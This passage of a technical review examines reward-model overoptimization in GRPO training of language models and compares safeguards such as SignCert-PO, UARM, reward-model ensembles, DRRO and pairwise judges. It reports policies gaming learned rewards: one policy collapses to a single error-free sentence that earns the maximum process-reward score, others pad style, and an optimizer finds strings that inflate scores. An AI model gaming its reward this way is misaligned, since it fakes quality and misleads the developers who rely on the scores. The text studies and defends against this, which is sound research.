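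### GRPO on learned scores with an answer key

Mathematics and code allow a cleaner test because a policy can train on a learned score while a verifier that doesn't influence training measures the policy's true accuracy.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and process reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. In one run, the reward was the score after the last step from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model that estimates the chance of eventual success. In the other, it was the lowest score of any step from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checks each step for errors.

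| Reward model | Reward during training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | To 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The policies learned different shortcuts. The policy trained with the Skywork reward model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of its reward depended on style by rephrasing its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain. The other 57 percent survived rephrasing but didn't necessarily come from better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems barely changed.

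When trained against the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up giving the same reply every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no errors, so a reward model that checks for errors gives it the maximum score.

Tests before training had not predicted this. The Qwen model's scores had hardly changed in response to changes in style. The model had also resisted an attack in which an optimizer searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The same attack had raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. Yet the Qwen model failed faster under GRPO, because the policy could replace the whole solution instead of only adding a string to it.

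These are extreme cases. The starting policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy with some correct answers in most groups might have learned something useful from the same scores. The Skywork run is also better evidence that quality failed to rise than that it fell, and process reward models differ from models of human preference.

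Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *CodeScaler*. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems with different rewards, then ran its programs against real tests. The table shows the average share of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.0% |
| General Skywork reward model | 29.3% |
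| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2% |
| Test results | 37.0% |
| CodeScaler reward model | 38.6% |

Training with every reward model improved on the starting point. In a longer experiment with 44,000 problems, however, training with the Skywork model broke down. The answers became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly, so this was instability rather than overoptimization in the strict sense. With AceCodeRM, performance declined continuously. Training with CodeScaler remained stable and reached 39.6 percent.

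Benchmark accuracy didn't predict these results. The Skywork model scored 73.6 percent on the code portion of RM-Bench and AceCodeRM scored 66.9 percent, but training with AceCodeRM produced the better policy.

The CodeScaler reward model differs mainly in its training data. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy with real tests and saved the programs it wrote during training. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, so the reward model learned from the kinds of programs a policy writes as it improves. Repeated retraining has the same aim. Zhu and colleagues also gave unreadable code a reward of zero. Adding this rule to the Skywork model raised the average score by 2.7 points, and replacing the Skywork model with CodeScaler's raised it by another 6.6.

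GRPO with a learned score therefore does not always lead to overoptimization. But the labels in this case came from tests, and labels for fiction or personal advice are less certain.

### How the division weakens the KL penalty

GRPO's division could make overoptimization worse on particular prompts. Vojnovic and Yun showed that in very large groups it is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient by the standard deviation of the scores. A similar result holds for a single update in a group of any size. For one prompt, let g be the gradient of the expected score and h the gradient of the KL divergence. Treating the group's standard deviation σ as fixed during the step, and leaving out clipping, the update follows

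g/σ − β · h = (1/σ) · ( g − βσ · h )

The expression in parentheses is Dr. GRPO's gradient with a KL coefficient of βσ instead of β. The factor 1/σ in front changes the length of the step but not the balance between the score and the penalty.

The earlier group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.408, and the group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.041. With β = 0.04, their effective KL coefficients are 0.016 and 0.0016, so the penalty is ten times weaker for the group with close scores.

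If σ stayed fixed until training on the prompt settled, the usual KL-penalized solution would multiply the odds of the best answer over the worst by exp(gap/βσ). The gap and σ are both ten times smaller in the second group, so the exponent is about 61 in both groups. Under Dr. GRPO, the exponent would be 25 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so a gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 12. In practice, σ usually shrinks during training, which weakens the penalty further.

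An idealized update shows the harm this does. The update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the advantage and η is small, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Its KL divergence is η²/2 times the average squared advantage. Under GRPO, the average squared advantage is 1 on every prompt, so the policy moves equally far on each one. Under Dr. GRPO, the average squared advantage is the variance of the prompt's scores. The next table uses the earlier example of random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, where s is again the standard deviation of true quality.

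| | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of a GRPO step | 0.50 η² | 0.50 η² |
| Quality gained in a GRPO step | 0.96 η | 0.03 η |
| KL divergence of a Dr. GRPO step | 0.55 η² | 0.05 η² |
| Quality gained in a Dr. GRPO step | 1.00 η | 0.01 η |

GRPO moves the policy as far on the second prompt as on the first but gains only a thirtieth as much quality. Dr. GRPO moves it about an eleventh as far on the second prompt as on the first, which may still be too far. In the formula from Choi and colleagues, the gain is proportional to ρ · s · √KL, so dividing a fixed total divergence between prompts in proportion to (ρs)² gives the largest total gain. In this example, the first prompt should get about 900 times as much divergence as the second.

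As before, random errors mostly waste this extra movement, while a consistent bias can change the policy's behavior. We don't know how much of the overoptimization in real GRPO runs comes from the weakened penalty.

### The KL coefficient, reference resets and early stopping

Raising β strengthens the penalty on every prompt by the same factor, so the tenfold difference between the two example groups remains. A β high enough to restrain the policy on prompts where reward-model scores are close may therefore limit learning on prompts where they differ clearly. Using β/σ as each prompt's coefficient would remove the imbalance, because the update becomes (1/σ)(g − βh).

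Subtracting the KL penalty from the score before normalizing would have a similar effect, because the division then applies to both. PPO also subtracts the penalty from the reward, but *DeepSeek-R1* recommends against this because the penalty adds up over all the tokens of an answer, which may discourage long answers and keep the model from learning to reason at length. Discouraging long answers could be useful when the reward model overrates them.

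With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective coefficient of 0.0005. A reward gap of 0.1 would then multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰ if training ran to convergence. A penalty this weak barely limits the policy, so how far it moves depends on the number of training steps.

Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further. Immediately after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero however far both are from the original model. If training settled in each interval between resets and σ stayed fixed, m intervals would multiply the odds by exp(m · gap/βσ), the same as dividing β by m. DeepSeek replaced the reference because a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would limit how much it could explore. That is a good reason when a verifier supplies the reward, but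 a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the original model.

If the 400-step schedule started with the second stage, the reference during the first 300 steps of preference rewards was the policy from step 1,200, which those rewards had not yet affected. The reset at step 1,600 would then have carried whatever the policy had learned from them into the reference. Resetting the reference also doesn't replace retraining the reward model, because the gain predicted by Gao and colleagues comes from new labels on the policy's recent answers, which a reset doesn't provide.

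Resetting the reference policy can also make a collapse permanent. When a policy gives the same reply every time, as it did under the Qwen process reward model, all the scores in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty can then move the policy away from that reply, and it no longer does so if the collapsed policy becomes the new reference.

Early stopping limits the policy's total movement and doesn't depend on the reference model. In PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it worked as well as a KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score. Its only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

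The equivalence between early stopping and a KL penalty may not carry over to GRPO, where the penalty's strength relative to the scores differs from prompt to prompt. Stopping early reduces how far the policy moves on all prompts but doesn't change how GRPO divides that movement among them. A limit on the average KL divergence has the same weakness, because it counts movement on clear and noisy prompts equally. Deciding when to stop requires an independent measure, such as human ratings of saved checkpoints or a separate reward model trained on different preferences, because the training reward keeps rising after quality peaks.

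A controlled comparison of GRPO with PPO or RLOO under a gold score would help settle how much the division matters, but a literature search found none. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO, but only on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default value of λ, a setting that affects how PPO estimates advantages, but nearly matched it after tuning. An untuned baseline could therefore make a gold-score comparison misleading too.

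Such an experiment would train the same policy on the same reward model with each algorithm and several values of β. It should also plot the gold score against the proxy score, because KL divergence isn't comparable between optimizers. Prompts whose answers initially score close together should have separate curves from prompts whose answers initially score far apart. If the weakened penalty matters in practice, GRPO's gold score should fall first on the closely scored prompts, and the gold score on those prompts should fall later under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

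## Weighting each response by how far its score can be trusted

KL penalties and early stopping restrain the policy on every response, including those that the reward model scores correctly. A more selective approach estimates how reliable each score is and gives less reliable scores less influence on the update.

### SignCert-PO and the smallest change that flips a sign

An advantage's sign decides whether an answer becomes more or less likely, so Ono and colleagues measure how easily each advantage could change sign. They call their method SignCert-PO, for sign-certified policy optimization.

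The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h + b. The vector h contains the features that the rest of the network has extracted from the answer, and w contains their weights. Dr. GRPO's advantage is then

Aᵢ = w · (hᵢ − h̄)

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. Adding a vector d to the weights changes the advantage by d · (hᵢ − h̄), which is largest when d points along hᵢ − h̄. The shortest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

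Δᵢ = |Aᵢ| / ‖hᵢ − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this length the certified radius. It is small when an answer scores close to the group mean or has unusual features. SignCert-PO then assumes that the correct weights lie within a distance ε of the trained ones and uses the least favorable advantage in that range:

new advantage = (1 − ε/Δᵢ) · Aᵢ

This subtracts ε · ‖hᵢ − h̄‖ from the size of each advantage. When an answer's radius is smaller than ε, its advantage changes sign, so the policy suppresses an answer that scored above the mean. The trainer chooses ε for each batch so that a set share of the answers, between 10 and 50 percent in the experiments, have a radius below ε.

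The next table applies the formula to the familiar scores 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3, with assumed feature distances and ε = 0.14.

| Answer | Dr. GRPO advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| B | +0.1 | 1.2 | 0.083 | −0.68 | −0.07 |
| C | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.083 | −0.68 | +0.07 |
| D | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.60 |

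A and D are equally far from the mean score, but A loses half its advantage because its features are unusual. B and C swap signs. The new advantages add up to −0.25 instead of zero.

The reversals are hard to justify as estimates of quality. A doubtful advantage of +0.1 is weak evidence that an answer is better than average, but it isn't evidence that the answer is worse. Ono and colleagues note that averaging the advantage over a Bayesian distribution of plausible last layers gives the Dr. GRPO advantage, so the discount is a precaution against the worst case.

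The radius also accounts only for changes to the last layer, and a smaller change across the whole network could flip an advantage's sign. To check whether the radius is still informative, Ono and colleagues added random noise to all the reward model's parameters. The radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often an advantage kept its sign.

The derivation is for Dr. GRPO and gives only an approximate radius for ordinary GRPO. But the exact radius is the same for both, because ordinary GRPO divides the advantage by a positive standard deviation, which can't change its sign. Only the worst-case advantage needs an approximation in ordinary GRPO.

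### SignCert-PO against other safeguards

Ono and colleagues used the gold-score method on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). They compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and with three other safeguards. UWO (uncertainty-weighted optimization) averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them. BSPO discourages answers that an earlier policy would not write. AdvPO penalizes uncertainty, which it estimates from the reward model's last layer and training data. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

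| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
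| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote summaries, BSPO led by 12 points and even Dr. GRPO was slightly ahead of SignCert-PO. With the larger Qwen model, SignCert-PO's leads were smaller than the variation between runs. Several of the other methods' results come from a single run, and Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO. They tuned every method by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

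SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr. GRPO in the first column comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. At its best point during training, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for SignCert-PO. A developer with a gold score could have recovered most of the difference by stopping early. Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent answers brought Dr. GRPO to 57.6 percent, and combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3 percent.

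SignCert-PO still needs a strong enough KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. SignCert-PO also doesn't help with every reward model. When Ono and colleagues used 20 times as much preference data, the reward model overfitted, and Dr. GRPO reached a 64 percent win rate while SignCert-PO reached at most 56 percent. Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate can also keep it from improving. In one of those SignCert-PO runs, the reward model was 69 percent accurate on the policy's answers, compared with 60 percent under Dr. GRPO, but the policy's win rate was only 43 percent.

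Most of the gain came from the size of the advantages. A simpler version ignored the feature distances and reduced every advantage by the same amount, reversing the smallest ones. It reached 54.3 percent on the Pythia 1B summaries. Because ε applies to the whole batch, this version weakens or reverses most advantages in a closely scored group, whereas GRPO's division enlarges them.

### UARM and the width of a predicted range

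Pan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. Their method, UARM (uncertainty-aware reward modeling), learns from numerical ratings rather than pairwise comparisons and predicts several quantiles of the rating an answer would receive. Each quantile has its own loss. For the 90 percent quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that 90 percent of ratings fall below. The predicted median is used as the score.

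The quantiles divide the rating scale into steps, narrow where ratings are common and wide where they are rare. A calibration stage uses held-out ratings to find how many adjacent steps an interval needs in order to contain 90 percent of them. For a new answer, UARM takes the shortest interval with that number of steps and converts its width into an error variance:

nᵢ² = (width / 1.645)²

This formula appears to contain a mistake. A 90 percent interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing by 1.645 makes the variance four times too large.

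UARM then estimates the variance of true quality, s², by subtracting the group's average error variance from the variance of its scores. If the result is negative, UARM uses a tiny positive number. The advantage is

Aᵢ = [ s² / (s² + nᵢ²) ] · (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group mean. The factor in brackets has a firmer basis than SignCert-PO's weight. If errors are independent of quality, multiplying rᵢ − m by this factor gives the best linear estimate of how far the answer's true quality lies from the mean. It approaches zero for a very wide interval but never reverses an update.

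When all the intervals are equally wide, the formula gives GRPO's advantage multiplied by s/√(s² + n²), the correlation between advantage and quality derived earlier. Pan and colleagues state that it reduces to ordinary GRPO in this case, but the extra factor makes closely matched groups count for less. If a group's scores vary no more than errors alone would make them vary, the group contributes almost nothing. UARM can therefore detect a near-tie, which neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO can do.

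However, the interval measures how much individual ratings vary, not the reward model's error. If people disagree about a joke, the interval will be wide even when the model predicts the median rating perfectly. The calibration also relies on new answers resembling the held-out ones, but training gradually changes what the policy writes.

Pan and colleagues tested whether UARM's uncertainty estimates identify which of its scores are accurate. They ranked the test answers by each method's uncertainty and measured how well that method's scores predicted the ratings of the more certain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain.

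| Dataset and rating | Random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, although its lead on HelpSteer was small. The largest improvement was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its average squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best competitor. In the paper's abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking and better alignment, but they report no results from training a policy.

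### Pessimism over several reward models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. A trainer must then combine each answer's scores into one number. Common choices are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which UWO uses.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Let p be the distribution of an answer's scores across the ensemble, and let Q be any alternative distribution. A cautious score is the lowest average that some Q can give, plus a charge for how far Q departs from p:

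min over Q of { average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

With a very large β, any departure from p costs too much, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, departures become free and the result is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, the formula gives exactly

μ − v/(2β)

which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, so that λ no longer needs tuning.

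Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 3 and a fifth gives it 1. The mean is 2.6 and the sample variance is 0.8.

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| 0.04 | 1.06 | −7.40 |

At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the approximation falls far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues warn that this happens at small β but still recommend the approximation as the default, because an ensemble of three to ten models gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With the weak KL penalties common in GRPO training, it would be safer to choose λ separately, which their framework also allows.

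Bradley-Terry training also leaves each reward model with an arbitrary offset for every prompt. If one model scores all the answers to a prompt lower than the other models do, the minimum rule copies that model's ranking. The offsets distort the variance across models too. Subtracting each model's group mean before combining the scores would remove the offsets. GRPO cancels any penalty that all the answers share, so the models' disagreement would then affect the advantages only where it differs between answers.

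The experimental evidence for ensembles is mixed. *A Unifying Lens*, which is purely theoretical, cites earlier work in which combining reward models cautiously reduced reward hacking. In Ono and colleagues' tests, UWO did worse than Dr. GRPO in all four summarization settings and better in both AlpacaFarm settings. They used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total size comparable, but three full-sized models did no better on the Pythia 1B summaries.

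### Guarding against regret

Pessimism can make a policy too timid. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from ordinary robust training, which considers every set of scores within a total distance δ of the learned ones and maximizes the policy's expected score in the worst case. For one prompt, this means maximizing

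expected score − δ · (largest probability of any answer)

The penalty is the same whether the most likely answer scores well or badly, so the policy spreads its probability across answers partly without regard to their scores.

Their alternative, DRRO, minimizes regret, the gap between the policy and the best possible policy under the same set of scores. The worst case adds the whole amount δ to one answer, and the objective becomes

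expected score − max over answers of ( rᵢ − δπᵢ )

where πᵢ is the answer's probability. The policy now hedges only toward high-scoring answers that it might be neglecting. With scores of 2.7, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.3 and δ = 0.8, ordinary robust training gives A and B a probability of 50 percent each. DRRO gives A 87.5 percent and B 12.5 percent. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's policy is at least as good whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly, but ranking errors are a large part of what a safeguard needs to handle.

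In practice, DRRO adds a bonus to each score and then applies GRPO's usual normalization. The bonus is proportional to

exp( (rᵢ − δπᵢ) / τ )

where τ controls how strongly it favors the top answer and the probabilities add up to 1 within the group. In the main version, δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The bonus doesn't assess whether an individual score is reliable. It is largest for an answer with a high score and a low probability, which could also describe a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates.

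Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged the results over five runs, and recorded each method's highest gold score.

| Method | Peak gain in gold score | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| UWO | 1.00 | 36 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ordinary robust training | 0.79 | 33 |

DRRO's peak was 13 percent higher than GRPO's, but its initial δ was set by comparing the reward model with a gold model on a small set of answers, which plain GRPO didn't need or use. Ordinary robust training received the same information and still finished last in this table, which supports the argument against guarding the policy's absolute score. All the models were small, so the size of the benefit for larger policies is uncertain.

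The benchmark also compares GRPO with PPO under a gold score, which the overoptimization studies described earlier did not do. GRPO's gold score peaked slightly higher than PPO's and at a larger KL divergence, so GRPO doesn't appear to have overoptimized sooner. But neither objective included a KL penalty, so the result can't show whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation does harm by weakening that penalty.

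### Correcting labels that a checker flips

When the reward is either 1 or 0, two numbers can describe its errors. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-negative rate, g, is the share of correct answers that fail. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward r with

(r − f) / (1 − f − g)

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A correct answer passes 70 percent of the time, so its reward averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20 percent of the time, so its reward averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The errors cancel on average, but the formula doesn't show which passes are false.

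This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalization cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. Dr. GRPO keeps the scaling because it does not divide by the standard deviation. But El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts in their experiments, so the correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by the same number, 2 in this example, which is nearly equivalent to halving the KL coefficient.

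They estimated the error rates of existing reward models on answers of known correctness, then trained small policies on the models' pass-or-fail judgments. On school mathematics problems, the largest gain with Dr. GRPO was from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. On programming problems, one model improved from 9.0 to 10.5 percent and another from 8.6 to 8.7. In a test with artificial errors, a corrected Llama model reached 71.0 percent, compared with 65.7 percent after training on error-free rewards. Removing errors can't by itself explain the higher result, but larger updates relative to the KL penalty might.

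In one set of runs with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction but kept the usual divisor. By their own algebra, this should produce the same advantages as no correction, but accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent. They take the drop as evidence that the correction needs the adjusted divisor, but it probably reflects variation between runs. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than this 3.7-point drop, so they could also be due to chance.

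### When noisy labels still teach

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how much error GRPO can tolerate. On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / σ

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that pass and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If the difference in rates is positive, correct answers become more common. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of this difference.

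The policy improves on average if correct answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones, even when most of the answers that pass are wrong. Suppose 1 percent of a policy's answers are correct, and 70 percent of correct answers pass, as do 20 percent of wrong ones. Wrong answers that pass then outnumber correct ones by about 28 to 1, but the policy still improves on average.

Rad and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, errors slow learning but don't change the final policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors make the final policy worse. Both can be right because El Mansouri and colleagues include a KL penalty. Errors weaken the pull toward correct answers but not the penalty's pull toward the reference model, so the two pulls balance at a lower accuracy.

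Both analyses assume that errors occur at random, with the same rates for all wrong answers to a prompt, but a deterministic checker repeats its mistakes. If one kind of wrong answer always passes while correct answers pass 70 percent of the time, training favors that wrong answer. The false-positive rate may look low at first because the policy rarely writes such answers, then rise as they become more common.

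### Why continuous scores need more than an error rate

A reward model's continuous score has no false-positive rate because no cutoff defines a pass. El Mansouri and colleagues solve this by choosing a cutoff and converting the scores to 1 or 0. This discards the differences between good answers. A Bradley-Terry model's scores also have a different offset for each prompt, so a single cutoff could be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.

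The threshold found by Rad and colleagues does have a counterpart. If a share p of the answers is correct, the covariance between the observed reward and correctness is

p(1 − p) · (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

so their condition requires this covariance to be positive. For continuous scores, an idealized small update likewise improves average quality when score and quality have a positive covariance over the policy's current answers. But no pair of fixed rates determines that covariance. It depends on which answers the policy writes and can turn negative during training, for example once further padding raises the score and lowers quality. Rescaling the scores wouldn't restore the correct sign.

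The other methods also fail to catch errors that reward models make with confidence. SignCert-PO gives an overrated answer a large radius if its score is far above the mean and its features are ordinary. UARM predicts a narrow interval for padded answers if raters consistently preferred them. If five reward models all give a bad answer a score of 20, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score are all 20. DRRO's bonus may even increase the bad answer's lead.

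Ono et al. and Hahami et al. both cite earlier experiments in which ensemble members failed in the same ways. Retraining a reward model on the same preferences with a new random seed is unlikely to expose a bias in those preferences.

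## Scalar models, pairwise judges and rubrics for helpfulness and writing

Changing the judge's task can also limit a reward model's errors. A judge can compare an answer with another answer or check it against written criteria, instead of scoring it in isolation.

### What each kind of judge reads and returns

A scalar reward model outputs a number with no explanation. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It can compare two answers or grade one against a rubric, a list of criteria often specific to the prompt.

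| | Scalar reward model | Pairwise generative judge | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Prompt and one answer | Prompt and two answers | Prompt, one answer and the criteria |
| Returns | One number | A critique, then two scores or a preference | A verdict on each criterion, or one overall score |
| Route to an advantage | Subtract the group mean, often divide by the standard deviation | Use wins directly, or turn the comparisons into scores and proceed as with a scalar model | Add up the points and proceed as with a scalar model |
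| Typical errors | Overrates length and style | Favors an answer for its position; the verdict depends on the opponent | Ignores qualities missing from the criteria; gives many answers the same score |

Some methods combine these types of reward. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge uses a rubric to pick winners among several answers, and Weng and colleagues combine rubric grades with an overall score and programmed checks.

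A generative judge writes a critique on every call, so the compute it uses depends heavily on how many calls a group needs. *RankBuffer* tested a method that runs three knockout tournaments for each group of eight, which takes 21 comparisons.

| Scheme | Calls for G answers | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | G | 8 | 16 |
| Each answer against a fixed outside answer | G | 8 | 16 |
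| Each answer against one member of the group | G − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Each answer against the next, in a circle | G | 8 | 16 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 3(G − 1) | 21 | 45 |
| Every pair | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| One rubric criterion per call, 22 criteria | 22G | 176 | 352 |

*CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, turns a rubric into a reward as follows:

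reward = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points), held between 0 and 1

A rubric can give negative points for undesirable content. If the criteria are worth 5, 3, 2 and −4, an answer that meets the first two and the negative one gets (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. An answer that meets only the negative one has its score raised from −0.4 to 0, the same as an empty answer, so the policy can't learn which is worse.

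A stricter reward works like a verifier's, giving 1 to an answer that meets every criterion and 0 to all others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, reports that this reward produced more fully correct answers than averaging the criteria did. The prompts had about 22 criteria each. If a policy meets each of 22 criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, 32 percent of its answers pass. If it meets each one 80 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent pass, and 89 percent of groups of 16 answers contain no passing answer and so produce no update.

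Studies disagree on whether generative judges are better than scalar models. *GRAM* (2025) found that they rank answers more accurately on unfamiliar kinds of data. *CHARM* (2025) found that, like scalar models, they overrate answers from particular language models. In *R3* (2025), GRPO with a generative judge was generally weaker and less stable than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *R3* suggests that poorly calibrated scores caused this, because GRPO's advantages depend on the sizes of the scores, while DPO uses only which answer won.

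### Writing-Zero's pairwise judge

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with a pairwise judge built from the same base model. For each pair of answers, the judge writes principles suited to the request, critiques both answers, and scores each from 0 to 10. The method adapts DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025).

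Jia and colleagues started with 30,000 preference pairs about writing and used a scalar reward model to select about 10,000 in which the winner scored high and clearly above the loser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample critiques, but it favored whichever answer came first about 60 percent of the time. They therefore showed it 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept the 500 on which both verdicts matched the recorded preference.

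After fine-tuning the judge on these critiques, they trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for ranking a pair correctly and −1 for ranking it wrongly, but a correct ranking earned less if the two scores were less than 2 points apart. They skipped pairs that the judge always got right or always got wrong. Late in training this removed over 95 percent of the pairs, and they stopped early because of the cost, so the judge could probably have been more accurate.

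### One sampled answer as the reference

The policy's training algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one answer from each group at random and compares the others with it:

Aᵢ = +1 if answer i scores higher than the reference, −1 otherwise

BRPO uses this number directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing. It discards a prompt if the advantages are too one-sided. To keep a prompt with a group of 16 answers, between 4 and 12 of them must beat the reference.

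Because the reference comes from the current policy, it improves as the policy does. A fixed reference would become too easy to beat.

BRPO is closely related to the ranking methods described earlier. Suppose the judge is consistent and never ties, and ignore the filter. Averaged over all the other answers that could serve as the reference, the answer with rank ρ gets

(G + 1 − 2ρ) / (G − 1)

which is exactly half of GOPO's advantage. For a group of four, the averages are +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1. Any single step uses only one reference, so a weak reference can give +1 to mediocre answers. BRPO is thus a noisy estimate of an answer's rank that needs 15 comparisons for a group of 16, where comparing every pair would take 120.

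Jia and colleagues' claim that the advantages average zero is wrong when the judge votes more than once, because an answer must win every vote to get +1. If an answer is as good as the reference and each of two votes is an independent coin toss, the answer wins both a quarter of the time, and its advantage averages −0.5.

### Writing-Zero's results and resistance to hacking

Jia and colleagues compared their method with GRPO using a scalar reward model, starting once from the base model and once from a model already fine-tuned for writing. They tested the trained models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on an in-house set of 211 requests. A separate scalar model trained on human annotations scores the answers to the in-house requests.

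| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

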